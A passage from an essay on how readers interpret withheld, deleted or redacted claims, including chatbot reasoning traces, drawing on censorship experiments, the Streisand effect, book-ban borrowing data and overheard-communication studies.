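P(withheld if true) = 0.6q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.5q

P(withheld if false) = 0.3q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 − 0.2q

Belief rises only if the first is larger than the second, which requires 0.7q > 0.4, or q > 4/7 (about 0.57). This threshold is the same whatever the user believed about zinc beforehand.

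| Probability of the censor story (q) | Withheld if true | Withheld if false | Belief after noticing the omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 8% |
| 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.45 | 18% |
| 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 27% |
| 4/7 | 0.386 | 0.386 | 30% |
| 0.75 | 0.475 | 0.35 | 37% |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 46% |

A user who finds the two stories equally likely should therefore believe the claim slightly less. The omission hardly helps the user choose between the stories, because a claim with a 30% chance of being true has a 39% chance of being withheld in the censor story and a 38% chance in the careful-model story. So the user has to base q on what they already think of the company and its model.

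If people disagree about q, their beliefs will move in opposite directions. If half of a group is certain of the censor story and the other half is certain of the careful-model story, the group's average belief falls from 30% to 27%. The withholding effect is then only −3 points, although each person's belief has moved by at least 16 points.

Neither story includes the most ordinary reason for an omission, which is that answers are short. Suppose the user is 80% sure that the model drops nine out of ten claims in its traces, whether or not they are true, and gives the remaining 20% to the censor story. A true claim is then withheld with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84 and a false one with probability 0.78. Belief rises from 30% to only 32%. If the remaining 20% goes to the careful-model story instead, belief falls to 28%. Quiet omission should therefore have little influence on anyone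 who knows how much of a trace the answer normally leaves out. Visible deletion is different, because the need to save space doesn't explain removing a finished paragraph from the screen.

Economists use similar reasoning to study what people should conclude from silence. In the basic model in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026), a sender who may have information reveals it if it is favourable enough and otherwise stays silent. The receiver can't tell concealment from ignorance, but the more likely it is that the sender was informed, the more likely it is that silence means concealment. A reasoning trace removes the uncertainty about whether the sender was informed, since a user who has read about zinc in the trace knows that the AI model had the claim available. But the economists' receiver also knows what the sender would want to hide, and the user usually has no equivalent knowledge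 about the AI model.

### Who the reader thinks removed it

In an online survey experiment in China, Wong and Liang (2021) found that respondents rated a news item as more credible when they believed the state had censored it. Awareness of censorship also made people less willing to seek help from the government. They argue that censoring an issue signals that the government is unable to deal with it.

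The baseline for that comparison was people who believed the sender had deleted the item, so everyone was thinking about deleted news and they differed in whom they held responsible. The difference between two explanations for a disappearance can be much larger than the effect of withholding. In the zinc example, belief differs by 38 points between the censor story and the careful-model story, although the censor story raises it by only 16. Wong and Liang's result could occur even if state censorship had no effect on credibility and deletion by the sender reduced it.

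Deletion by the sender is often a good reason for doubt. According to Global Voices, an international network of writers and translators, Chinese news outlets wrongly reported that a bus that plunged into a river in Chongqing had swerved to avoid a woman driving on the wrong side of the road. The outlets took their stories down two days later, and the removal notices on WeChat, China's main messaging app, showed that the publishers themselves had deleted the posts. After surveillance footage came out, the censorship authorities targeted critical commentary. Readers would have been right to treat a deleted post about the crash differently depending on who the notice said had removed it.

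Survey respondents also gave their own view of who had deleted the news, so their belief in the news may have affected that answer as well as the other way round. Someone who already finds a report of official corruption convincing may conclude that only the state would have wanted to delete it. The same problem affects *Censorship Can be Counterproductive* (2020), which combined statistical analysis with interviews in China and found that people are more likely to believe a rumour when they think it is more likely to be censored. People might believe a rumour because they expect it to be censored, or they might think censors would worry about a rumour that already seems credible. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning what people are told about who removed an item.

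*Censorship Can be Counterproductive* also found that censorship can increase people's trust in state media over foreign news during a public crisis, even among citizens who know that the government controls what state media publish. In a crisis, people may see false rumours as the greater danger and view removal as careful editing. Some people interviewed for *Cooperative Dynamics of Censorship, Misinformation, and Influence Operations* (2025) who had lived with censorship, in countries including Iran, Cuba and Saudi Arabia, had seen it used to stop false information from spreading. Others said that censorship encourages speculation. One participant from Turkey said that people who lose access to legitimate information turn to unreliable sources.

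A remover's record should affect how people interpret its next removal, and there is some evidence that it does. *When “Fake News” Becomes Real* examines the Chinese government's denials of rumours that later proved true. The best-known example is the case of Li Wenliang, a doctor the authorities reprimanded for warning of a SARS-like disease at the start of the Covid-19 outbreak and honoured as a martyr a few months later. Big Think describes a follow-up survey in which people read a new rumour and a government denial. Some had learned three weeks earlier that the government had falsely denied another rumour, and they were much less likely to believe the new denial than those who had not. In the zinc example, if such a discovery raised a user's q from 0.5 to 0.75, withholding the claim would increase their belief in it instead of slightly reducing it.

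Discovering that a denial was false may damage trust more than discovering that someone deleted a true report, because a denial asserts that the claim is false and a deletion doesn't. People who judge from the cases that come to mind will probably overestimate the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely censors are to suppress a true report than a false one. Suppressed reports that turn out to be right, like Li's, become famous, while few people remember the false rumours that censors removed in the same week.

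The effect of censorship also depends on what else the censor removes. PoliSciData summarises research that used 28 million censored articles and two survey experiments in China. The research proposes that people object less to censorship and to the government when they learn that the authorities censor nonpolitical content as well as political content. It measured these attitudes, not belief in the censored articles. But something similar should hold for belief, because if a censor deletes recipes and celebrity gossip along with political reports, any single deletion is weaker evidence that the text was true and dangerous. This is one reason to expect that users of a chatbot with a filter that removes too much will stop drawing conclusions from what it deletes.

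### Black bars and state secrets

Researchers have also tested what people conclude from text that an authority has blacked out. Two online experiments used documents about TWA Flight 800, which exploded off New York in 1996, killing all 230 people on board. Official investigations blamed an electrical malfunction, but some people believe that a US Navy missile hit the plane and that the government covered it up. All participants first read a short article that mentioned both accounts. One group then read genuine documents from the investigation, including radar evidence and a transcript of pilots talking to air traffic control. A second group read the same documents with added black bars that covered none of the text the first group read. A control group read recipes from a 1930s cookbook.

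Participants then rated five statements about the crash, including one about whether the government was covering up the cause. The table shows the share of participants whose average rating leaned towards the conspiracy theory.

| Experiment | Cookbook | Documents without black bars | Documents with black bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (2,524 people), no reason given for the bars | 26% | 18% | 24% |
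| Second (2,515 people), bars explained | 29% | 20% | 24% |

The black bars raised belief in the conspiracy by six percentage points in the first experiment and four in the second. In the second, a note explained that the government had removed details to protect aviation safety and national security, but the bars still had a small effect, about a tenth of a standard deviation in the average ratings. The note gave people no reason to think the hidden material was false, just as telling jurors that the police obtained a confession illegally gives them no reason to think the confession was false.

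People who saw redacted documents were never more inclined to believe in a conspiracy than the cookbook group, who saw no documents. The share inclined to believe was two points lower in the first experiment, which could be chance, and five points lower in the second, where average belief was also reliably lower. The documents argued against the conspiracy, and the redactions cancelled part of their influence. The data suggest that publishing the redacted documents was harmless at worst, although the summary "redactions increase conspiracy beliefs" on its own suggests that the public would have been calmer if the government had published nothing.

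The nearest equivalent in a chatbot is an answer that argues against a claim and is visibly missing a passage, rather than a claim that was itself withheld. Someone who asks whether a vaccine is dangerous and sees a paragraph vanish from a reassuring reply may find the rest less reassuring. Participants also had to imagine what was under the bars, and could imagine something as damning as they liked, whereas someone who has read a withheld claim knows what it said.

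One result fits the Bayesian account badly. Under that account, people who distrust the authorities should have a high q and react most strongly to black bars. The researchers measured how inclined people were to believe conspiracy theories in general, for example by asking whether a small and secretive group decides much of what happens in the world. The effect of the bars did not differ consistently between high and low scorers. In the first experiment, it was clear only among people without such inclinations. Perhaps the others already assumed that the government was hiding something, so they learned nothing new from the bars.

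Secrecy can also make information look better when nobody suspects a cover-up. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) found in three experiments on American foreign policy that people use secrecy as a cue to quality. The researchers' New York Times article, *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, describes two of the experiments. In one, people read two real policy papers from 1995, by the State Department and the National Security Council, with opposite positions on whether the United States should intervene to stop a sale of fighter jets between other countries. The researchers randomly described one paper as previously classified and the other as always public. Most people thought the paper labeled "classified" was more accurate and better reasoned. In the other experiment, people read a 1978 memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. Those who were told it had once been secret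 rated it as more accurate and useful, and thought better of the decisions based on it.

These participants may have had good reason to trust the secret information. Governments sometimes classify information because it came from a well-placed spy or an expensive satellite, so secret information can be better than what is in the newspapers. But that reasoning depends on why the information was secret. Officials kept the memo from the public while using it themselves, which suggests that they trusted it. When a chatbot leaves zinc out of its answer, the user sees no sign that anyone is using the zinc claim. The secrecy experiments would apply more directly if users believed that a company kept its model's best information for itself.

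People can also read partial secrecy as good news. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) draws on two survey experiments to argue that selective revelations by unnamed officials can increase support for military action because people infer that the policy is succeeding. Like the classified label, an anonymous briefing suggests that insiders know more than they can say. People who think the officials are competent will draw different conclusions than those who suspect a cover-up.

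### When someone calls a claim forbidden

Different people may therefore read the same act of withholding in opposite ways. *Forbidden knowledge claims polarize beliefs and critical thinking across political lines* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) describes the clearest evidence, which comes from three studies by Victoria Parker and colleagues. In the first, 1,000 people, balanced between liberals and conservatives, saw three Covid-19 headlines about a possible laboratory origin, alternative treatments and the risks of vaccines. One group saw neutral versions, such as one about new reports on possible risks, while the other saw versions that described the information as forbidden, for instance by saying that "NO ONE is allowed to talk about" it. Everyone rated how attractive, believable and censored the headlines were on 11-point scales.

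Liberals believed the forbidden versions less than the neutral ones and found them less attractive. Conservatives rated both versions highly. The forbidden framing widened the gap between the two groups by lowering belief among liberals, without raising it among conservatives.

Another 390 people imagined that someone had censored information on the same topics, and answered questions about what this would mean. Liberals generally took censorship as a sign that the information was false or harmful, while conservatives took it as a sign that powerful people were suppressing something valuable. Parker and colleagues call the second reading a reactance interpretation, but people can draw this conclusion about the evidence without feeling an urge to restore a freedom. In the terms used above, conservatives had a high q for these topics and liberals a low one.

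If so, the forbidden label should have increased conservatives' belief, and it didn't. Most likely, they had already made the inference. Conservatives rated the headlines as more censored than liberals did in both versions, and a label can't add much for someone who already assumes censorship. Their belief was also high to begin with, which left less room for it to rise. Similarly, if a chatbot has a reputation for censorship, a user who expects it to delete criticism of a government may have taken that into account before the text disappears.

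The liberals' reaction also has a rival explanation. The forbidden headlines were partly in capital letters and sounded like clickbait, so liberals may have distrusted the writer without drawing any conclusion about censorship. In a chat window, the user sees the text disappear and doesn't have to rely on someone else's claim that it was removed.

In the last study, 973 people read an invented headline about vaccine risks, framed as either forbidden or neutral, and then an article with data. To interpret the data correctly, they had to compare proportions. Suppose 200 of 1,000 vaccinated people and 30 of 100 unvaccinated people develop severe symptoms. There are more cases among the vaccinated, but their risk is lower, at 20% compared with 30%. The study's data also showed that vaccination did not increase the risk. Conservatives who saw the forbidden framing were more likely to conclude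 that it did than conservatives who saw the neutral framing or liberals in either group.

Someone who takes censorship as evidence for a claim should add that evidence to whatever the data show. These participants apparently went further and let the framing change what they thought the data showed, so they counted the censorship twice. The same could happen to a user who looks up a withheld claim. If the claim seems true because it was withheld, a weak source that supports it may look stronger than it is, and the user may stop searching there.

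All the headlines in these studies favoured the conservative side, so the results can't show whether liberals would react differently to the suppression of a claim they liked, though they might well. *Political censorship feels acceptable when ideas seem harmful and false* reports that Americans generally say they oppose censorship but do censor material that seems harmful and false to them, and that this material often comes from their political opponents. People whose own side removes a claim therefore have some reason to take the removal as a sign that the claim is false, since they would remove claims for that reason themselves. People on the other side can reasonably suspect that the remover has mistaken a politically inconvenient claim for a false one.

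### When the reader has already seen the claim

A strong objection to applying any of this to a withheld claim is that the user has already seen the claim. People draw conclusions from suppression when they can't see what was suppressed, but a user who has read a claim and the reasons for it in a trace can judge it directly, and may not need a clue as indirect as its later removal.

The arithmetic supports this for users who know the subject. The censor story doubles the odds that a claim is true, which moves someone who is already 95% sure to 97%, and someone at 2% to 4%. Someone at 30% rises 16 points, to 46%. A historian who sees a chatbot delete a sentence about the 1989 massacre in Beijing learns something about the chatbot and almost nothing about the massacre. But the sentence "zinc lozenges shorten a cold by about a day" gives no evidence to a user who doesn't know whether zinc works.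 Many claims in traces are similarly short and unsourced.

Experiments in which people could see all the content are also evidence against the strongest form of the objection. Participants in the studies by Travers and colleagues read the documents themselves, and a label about the documents' past still influenced how accurate they seemed. Few of these participants probably knew much about arms sales in 1978. In Parker's last study, the figures that refuted the headline were on the page. Content can outweigh a cue when people are able to evaluate the content, but these participants either couldn't evaluate it or didn't try.

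The subject of the claim may matter more because it helps the user guess who removed the claim and why. The user who lost a story about a child eating ice cream had good reason to blame a crude filter, which removes true and false text alike. When DeepSeek's app deletes an account of the massacre, the subject suggests political censorship. Black bars hide this clue, so people who have seen the withheld text should be better than readers of redacted documents at distinguishing censorship from other reasons for removal. That can strengthen or weaken the effect of withholding on belief, depending on what they saw.

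When a trace includes a stated reason for dropping the claim, such as "the trials on zinc are weak, so I'll leave it out", the omission provides no evidence beyond the rejection itself. A user who believes the stated reason expects the answer to leave out zinc whether or not the claim is true, so both probabilities in the likelihood ratio are close to 1. The omission becomes informative again if the user doubts that the stated reason is the real one.

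### What a reader would have to believe

A positive withholding effect requires the reader to believe that whoever removed the claim is more inclined to remove true claims than false ones, not just that someone censored it. The reader must also consider this explanation sufficiently more likely than the model removing errors. In the zinc example, its probability had to exceed 57%. This threshold rises as the model gets better at removing errors. If a careful model dropped 5% of true claims and 80% of false ones, the probability would have to exceed 71%. A growing reputation for accuracy should therefore make omissions look more like corrections, as long as the company's reputation for honesty grows too.

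Users may not infer on their own, however, that a model left out a claim out of caution. Participants in the refusal experiment by Nahar and colleagues didn't take refusals as a sign of caution. If people don't see caution when they are told the system lacks the information to answer, they are unlikely to see it when a sentence about zinc is missing without explanation. The withholding effect of quiet omission would then be near zero, whereas a well-informed reader might believe the claim somewhat less.

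The reader also has to trust whoever wrote the claim, which is harder when the model itself withheld it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that chatbots are less persuasive when people see them as politically biased. Suppose distrust of the model lowers a user's initial belief in the zinc claim from 30% to 15%. Even if the user is certain of the censor story, belief then rises only to 26%. Withholding the claim has raised belief by 11 points, but this user still believes it less than a trusting user did before it was withheld. A user who trusts the model but distrusts a separate filter starts at 30% and ends at 46%.

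Readers also have to notice that something was withheld to treat its suppression as evidence of truth. Qiu and colleagues warn that DeepSeek's answers can look complete and impartial while leaving out key facts, which would keep readers from making this inference in the cases where it is most justified. The conditions are easiest to meet when software visibly deletes a model's accurate-sounding paragraph about a government known to censor the subject, and the user didn't already believe the paragraph. If a remedy is missing from an answer about colds, with no sign of a deletion, a user would have to suspect that the company had something to gain from the omission before making the same inference.

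## The Streisand effect

Repetition, reactance and suspicion affect what a person believes after reading a claim. Withholding a claim can also change how many people read it. In the Streisand effect, an attempt to suppress information causes more people to see it. More people could then come to believe the claim, even if no individual reader finds it more believable because it was withheld.

*The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire* (Jansen and Martin, 2015) uses as its main example the lawsuit that gave the effect its name. In February 2003, the singer Barbra Streisand demanded $50 million from a photographer and an online photo company over a picture that showed her Malibu house, one of thousands in a public database of the California coast. Before the lawsuit, the picture had six downloads, two of them by her lawyers. Within a month of the publicity, it had more than 420,000. The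 pattern is much older than the internet. The Roman historian Tacitus remarked that people eagerly sought out writings banned under Nero and forgot them once they were easy to get.

The word "otherwise" is essential to the definition. Bradshaw (2020), in *Exploring the Streisand Effect*, distinguishes censorship that is counterproductive from censorship that merely fails. Suppose 1,000 people would have read an article if no one had tried to remove it. If a censor tries to remove it and 800 people still read it, the censorship was weak but had some effect. There is a Streisand effect only if more than 1,000 people read it.

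Censors can also damage their own reputations without attracting new readers. In 2012, a Scottish council banned nine-year-old Martha Payne from photographing her school lunches for her blog, then reversed the ban after an outcry. Jansen and Martin count this as a case of backfire. Bradshaw points out that the blog was already fairly well known, and suspects the council lost more in reputation than the blog gained in readers.

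There is little doubt about what would have happened to Streisand's photograph without the lawsuit, but most cases are less clear. Wikipedia's article *Streisand effect* describes how, in 2020, Twitter blocked a New York Post story about alleged corruption. Shares of the story rose from 5,500 to about 10,000 every 15 minutes shortly after the block. But shares of a new story can also rise without a block, so the comparison can't show how much of the rise the block caused.

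### Why famous cases mislead

People remember cases like Streisand's because the outcome is surprising. Jansen and Martin warn that studying only these cases leaves researchers with no control group, and that powerful censors usually win. The most successful suppression never becomes known, so Jansen and Martin look at information that a few people knew in detail and most people never heard about. One example is Echelon, an electronic spying system run by the United States and four allies. Investigators in Britain uncovered parts of it in the 1970s and 1980s, and a New Zealand researcher published a book about it in 1996. Most of the public remained unaware of such programmes until Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013.

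This bias can be strong. Suppose that out of 10,000 attempts at suppression, 100 backfire and 9,900 don't. If newspapers report half of the backfires and only one of the other attempts, 50 of the 51 cases that readers hear about will be backfires, so the backfire rate will appear to be 98% when it is actually 1%.

Bradshaw makes the same point, writing that "we can see the numerator, but not the denominator", and notes that most coverage recycles about ten examples. Google receives a vast number of requests to remove links, and almost none of them attract public attention. Bradshaw cites a study by Xue and colleagues of web addresses that Google had removed from its search results. When someone republished the addresses, traffic to the pages didn't rise on average, though it did in some cases. Bradshaw also cites a study by Nabi that found large increases in searches for blocked content in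 Turkey and Pakistan, but it covered prominent bans and the increases soon faded.

### Banned books

A fair test has to include the bans that nobody talked about. *Book Bans in American Libraries* (Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues, 2025) comes close, covering 468 books that school districts or public libraries in 24 American states had banned. Using borrowing figures for 38 states from January 2021 to June 2022, it compares the change after each book's first ban with the change for other titles that had been about as popular. The percentages below are calculated from the study's estimates.

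| Banned books | Change in borrowing relative to other titles |
|---|---|
| All 468 | +1.6% |
| The 25 with the most bans | +12% |
| The other 443 | +1.1%, not reliably different from zero |
| Among the 25, those with high visibility on Twitter | +25% |
| Among the 25, those with low visibility on Twitter | +1.5%, not reliably different from zero |

About one banned book in twenty therefore belonged to the group with a clear Streisand effect. These 25 books received much more news coverage than the rest, and borrowing of them rose by about 11% even in states with no bans. Publicity explains that rise more easily than a wish to recover a lost freedom, since readers in those states had lost nothing. The increase came entirely from less prolific authors. A ban can make people aware of an obscure book, whereas a well-known author's readers may already have heard of the banned one.

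The researchers counted tweets from both before and after the bans, so some books may have attracted tweets because more people were reading them. This weakens the Twitter result as evidence that publicity increased borrowing. The borrowing figures also combine all the libraries in a state, so they can't show whether children at the schools that removed a book read it less. The study measured access to the books, not belief. Many of the titles were novels, and borrowing a novel is little evidence that the reader accepts anything in it.

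### A blocked app

China's block of Instagram shows how a ban can reduce access to its target and increase access to other things. The government blocked the app on 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong. People in mainland China could then reach it only through a virtual private network (VPN), software that routes a connection through another country. Two political scientists collected location-tagged posts, and in their sample the number of people posting to Instagram from the mainland fell from an average of 6,368 a day to 3,376, which is the opposite of a Streisand effect by the strict definition.

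But the 53% who remained needed a VPN, and many evidently looked for one. One VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China. ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram* reports that users of an online forum were at one point posting several new VPN tutorials every minute. The VPNs also gave people access to sites that China had blocked for years. New Twitter accounts in the sample increased by more than 600% on the day of the block. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages, including pages about the 1989 massacre in Beijing, also rose.

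The researchers call this a gateway effect. People learn to evade censorship to keep access to something they are used to, then come across other forbidden material. Few of the new Twitter users seem to have joined for politics, since nearly 80% of the first accounts they followed belonged to entertainers or athletes. Yet by their second day, they were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users.

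The block is a more likely cause of the 2014 surge than the protests alone. The protests began three days before the surge, and Twitter use in Hong Kong didn't jump with it. The protests could still have caused the surge without any block, since Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) show in *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* that a crisis alone can lead people to evade censorship. The 2014 data cover what people downloaded, viewed and posted, so they show changes in access and attention but not in belief.

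### Free access to blocked news

Most people in China don't bother to evade the censors. According to the Open Technology Fund, which supports work against internet censorship, small obstacles deter them unless they have a strong reason to continue. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested what happens when the obstacles are removed. They recruited 1,807 students at two universities in Beijing, set aside 331 who already had tools for evading censorship, and gave 963 of the others free access to the uncensored internet for 18 months. They also encouraged 650 of those 963 to read foreign news.

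Access alone had very little effect. Only 55% of the students who received the access tool without encouragement activated it, while 86% of the students who won a free account with a video service activated it within a week. Fewer than 5% of the students who actively used the access tool regularly visited foreign news sites, even though it let them read forbidden news for free.

The encouragement began with newsletters about foreign news sites, but these had no visible effect on reading. Four quizzes followed, each worth $2.50, with answers on the front page of the New York Times Chinese edition. Students who had activated the tool then read the site for an average of 5.6 minutes a week and kept reading it after the quizzes ended. Chen and Yang conclude that the students had underestimated the value of uncensored news until they tried it.

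Their beliefs changed too. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from a research centre at Stanford, compares students newly exposed to the uncensored internet with students who had no exposure. The newly exposed students were 42.4% more likely to know about protests such as those in Hong Kong in 2014. Their trust in the Chinese government was 21.3% lower, and they rated its economic performance 1.25 points lower on a ten-point scale.

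These are exposure effects. Showing a withholding effect would require another group that read the same articles without knowing that China had blocked them. The changes may have come just from reading several months of unfamiliar news.

One episode in the experiment looks like attraction to something forbidden, but it could have another explanation. After China blocked The Economist in April 2016, students who noticed the block spent significantly more time on the magazine's site. However, the researchers hadn't randomly assigned who would notice. Students already interested in The Economist were probably the most likely to find out, and they may have read more because of the articles that had provoked the block.

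### News that viewers could check

Censorship can also backfire when people detect it, as it did in East Germany in 1989. State television suppressed and falsified news about the large numbers of people leaving the country, while West German programmes reported the departures. In *Sometimes Less is More*, Gläßel and Paula (2019) combined weekly surveys of approval of East German state television with daily data on West German news. They found that viewers disapproved of the censorship when conflicting reports from the West allowed them to detect it.

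The surveys measured attitudes to the censor's broadcasts. They didn't measure how many people saw the suppressed news or how much they believed it, so the result is evidence of reputational damage rather than of a Streisand effect. The result also doesn't show that viewers believed Western reports more because East German television had left them out, since the reports themselves gave viewers a reason to change their minds.

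Gläßel and Paula also warn that serious newspapers in democracies are easy to accuse of censorship, because they have to check facts and sometimes decide not to publish a doubtful story. The backlash depends on what people perceive, so an editor who drops a story for good reasons can still provoke it. A model that leaves out a weak claim about zinc is in a similar position if users discover the omission and see it as censorship.

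### When suppression backfires

Jansen and Martin explain backfire by looking at how censors prevent it. They list five methods that censors use to reduce outrage:

- hiding the censorship
- discrediting its target
- giving a favourable account of what happened, including by lying or blaming others
- using courts or other official channels to make the action look fair
- intimidating or rewarding the people involved

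If nobody notices the suppression, the censor may not need the other methods. Discrediting the target, giving favourable accounts of the suppression and using official procedures make people less likely to resent it once they notice it. Intimidation discourages people from passing the information on. On this view, suppression is most likely to backfire when people notice it, resent it and can easily get round it.

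An English court order from 2009 failed on all of these points. The commodity trader Trafigura had obtained the order, which stopped the Guardian from reporting a question in Parliament about the dumping of toxic waste and from revealing that the order existed. The newspaper announced that it couldn't report a parliamentary question. Twitter users worked out overnight which question it was, and Trafigura gave up by midday the next day.

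The larger studies support some of these conditions more than others. The book bans fit the condition that people must notice the censorship, since the 443 less conspicuous titles gained almost no readers. Resentment is harder to establish. It may have encouraged some people to borrow banned books, but an Instagram user might install a VPN just to keep posting photographs, without being angry at the government.

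Even when information is easy to get, people have to want it. Streisand's lawsuit created that interest by giving people a celebrity dispute to follow, and the photograph was easy to find online. The Beijing students also had easy access, and newsletters told them where to find blocked news, but most of them had no particular story they were eager to read.

### Screenshots of withheld claims

A chatbot user can create a Streisand effect by posting a screenshot of content the chatbot withheld. Suppose 1,000 people read the claim about zinc lozenges in a chatbot's reasoning trace, and the answer then leaves it out. In the invented zinc experiment, reading the claim raised average belief from 40 to 48, or to 45 if readers knew that the answer had left it out. Suppose someone then posts a screenshot that reaches another 50,000 people, who also know about the omission and react the same way. The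 table adds up the increase in belief across all readers and averages it over a population of a million.

| What happens | Readers | Rise per reader | Total rise | Average belief in the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers see no sign of the claim's later fate | 1,000 | 8 | 8,000 | 40.008 |
| Readers know it was withheld, and nobody shares it | 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 40.005 |
| Readers know it was withheld, and a screenshot spreads | 51,000 | 5 | 255,000 | 40.255 |

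The withholding effect is −3 in both of the last two rows, but total belief falls in one and rises about thirtyfold in the other. The screenshot would need to reach only 600 new people to offset the loss of 3 points each among the original 1,000. Even if each of the 50,000 new readers gained just one point, total belief would rise by 55,000 points.

The result depends heavily on how often screenshots spread. If 1 in 100 such cases produced a screenshot with 50,000 readers, the average total rise per case would be 5,000 + 250,000 ÷ 100 = 7,500, slightly less than the 8,000 from leaving readers with no sign that the claim was withheld. The two would be equal if 1.2% of cases produced such a screenshot. A company that judged the risk by the screenshots it had seen online would make the same mistake as someone who judged censorship by Streisand's photograph, because it would overlook the thousands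 of withheld claims that nobody shared.

Quiet omissions should seldom reach that rate, because few users will notice one and think it worth mentioning to others. Visible deletions make a better story, especially when the subject is political. Journalists and press-freedom campaigners described DeepSeek's vanishing answers about the 1989 massacre to readers who had never used the app. By contrast, the ChatGPT user who took quick screenshots of disappearing drafts wanted to keep an email, which few other people would want to read.

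The Chinese services that Ablove and colleagues tested deleted answers so inconsistently that people can often recover them easily. Someone who sees a screenshot can often ask the same question or try another model. But a chatbot's answer is harder for a crowd to look up than Streisand's photograph, which was the same for everyone, because a new answer may be worded differently or omit the claim from the start.

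Bradshaw argues that a large Streisand effect usually requires the target of censorship to resist and attract publicity, as the Guardian did. A model doesn't campaign to restore its deleted paragraph, so a user or journalist has to publicize the deletion. They may care more about exposing the company than about the claim, and readers could then learn that DeepSeek deletes answers about the massacre without learning anything new about the massacre.

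People who see a screenshot may also react differently from the original reader. A screenshot of one sentence about zinc can leave out the rejection forty lines later in the trace, so they may take the claim more seriously than someone who saw the whole text. A caption saying that the company is hiding the truth could make some of them believe the claim less, as "forbidden" headlines did among liberals in Parker's experiment. Screenshots are also easy to fake, and cautious readers may discount one they can't reproduce.

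If screenshots spread the way knowledge did among the Beijing students, most would not get far. A student whose roommate regularly read foreign news and knew about a sensitive event was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang calculated that this effect was too small for the news to reach most students, given how few had access. A public post can reach far more people than a conversation in a dormitory, but readers still have to care enough to pass it on.

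## Whether readers take visible reasoning for the model's candid opinion

A suppression inference starts from the reason someone removed a claim, but readers may also draw conclusions from where they found it. A final answer is written for the user, and the company has trained the model to make it helpful and safe. A reasoning trace seems more like something the user came across by accident, and people tend to expect more honesty from speakers who don't know they have an audience. According to the candour hypothesis, someone who reads in a trace that zinc lozenges shorten a cold by about a day takes this as the model's real opinion, and the final answer's advice about rest and fluids as what the model is willing to say in public.

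The hypothesis clearly predicts a larger exposure effect, because readers who think traces are unusually honest should believe a claim more after reading it in a trace than after reading the same sentence in an ordinary answer. The prediction for the withholding effect is weaker. People who have read the trace but not the answer already believe the claim more if they think the trace is candid. Learning that the answer leaves out zinc can increase that belief only if the omission makes the trace seem even more private.

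### Overheard messages

Elaine Walster and Leon Festinger published the classic experiments in 1962. In the first, Stanford students touring a psychology laboratory practised "blind listening" on graduate students who were supposedly using a room there as a lounge. Half believed the speakers knew they were being overheard, and the rest believed the speakers were unaware of it. Both groups heard the same six-minute tape, in which the speakers dismissed the link between smoking and lung cancer as a misconception. A week later, a different experimenter gave the students a questionnaire in class that appeared to come from the National Institutes of Health. Those who thought the speakers were unaware of them had moved further towards the speakers' view.

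Everyone heard the same words, so the difference must come from what listeners believed about the audience. A Macmillan psychology textbook gives the usual explanation that the second group had no reason to think the speakers were altering what they said. The speakers' claim was also false. Overhearing it made the speakers seem sincere, but it was not evidence that they knew anything about cancer.

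The effect has limits. Saito (2015), in *"Overheard" Persuasive Communication Using Agents*, notes that Walster and Festinger found it stronger when the topic was relevant to the listener. Timothy Brock, who later developed commodity theory, and Becker reported a failure in *Ineffectiveness of "overheard" counterpropaganda* (1965).

Two Japanese experiments used animated characters instead of people. In *Persuasion through overheard communication by life-like agents* (Suzuki and Yamada, 2004), one character promoted products on a shopping website, either directly to the user or to a second character while the user watched. Users said they were more likely to buy after watching the conversation. However, the overheard version also added a second character who, according to Saito, only made sounds of agreement in a later report of this work. An approving bystander may be persuasive in itself.

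Saito then varied the second character's reactions in an experiment with 45 students. On all four topics, which included rear seat belts and late-night snacks, opinions moved towards the message whether the second character always agreed, always disagreed or copied the student's reactions. No group heard the message directly, so the experiment can't show whether overhearing it helped. But some students who watched the second character agree with everything felt that both characters were trying to persuade them, and an overheard message presumably loses its advantage once it seems staged.

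These experiments support the first part of the candour hypothesis, that people believe a message more when it isn't meant for them. They don't test how people react to a later omission, because none of the speakers said something in private and then left it out of a public statement.

### Private thought, draft, performance or explanation

Chatbot users know the company has chosen to display the trace, so reading it can't seem as accidental as overhearing a conversation in a lounge. They might still think the model didn't generate it for readers. Their response when the answer leaves out zinc should depend on what they think the trace is.

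If users take the trace for private thought, the answer doesn't supersede it, so the omission gives them little reason to doubt the claim. If they take it for a draft, the answer replaces it, and the omission looks like a correction. Users who see the trace as a performance, meant to make the product look thoughtful, have little reason to believe the claim in the first place. They could also read the trace as an explanation of the answer, in which case a sentence about zinc that doesn't support the advice on rest and fluids is irrelevant.

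Comments from the experiment with law school admission problems fit the last description best. Fernandes and colleagues asked participants how they had used the chatbot. In the full-trace group, 35% had mainly taken answers from it, including one who "just followed exactly what it suggested". Another 31% had used the trace as a guide through the problem, 21% had compared it with their own reasoning, and 10% had found it a burden. Some had asked the model to shorten or simplify its reasoning, which suggests they saw it as an explanation meant for them rather than a private record. But the question was about use, so participants may have had views about what the trace was that they didn't mention.

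In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people with a high school education difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, together with an AI's answer. Depending on the group, participants also saw the full trace from DeepSeek-R1, a summary of it, or an explanation that another model wrote afterwards. After each problem, they said whether this text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 56.5% of the traces, 64.0% of the summaries and 83.0% of the explanations that defended the answer.

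Readers gave the trace the lowest rating, though people who regarded it as a direct view of the model's thinking might be expected to rate it highest. They may still have accepted that it was genuine and rated it low because it was hard to follow.

### Whether reasoning persuades because it seems private

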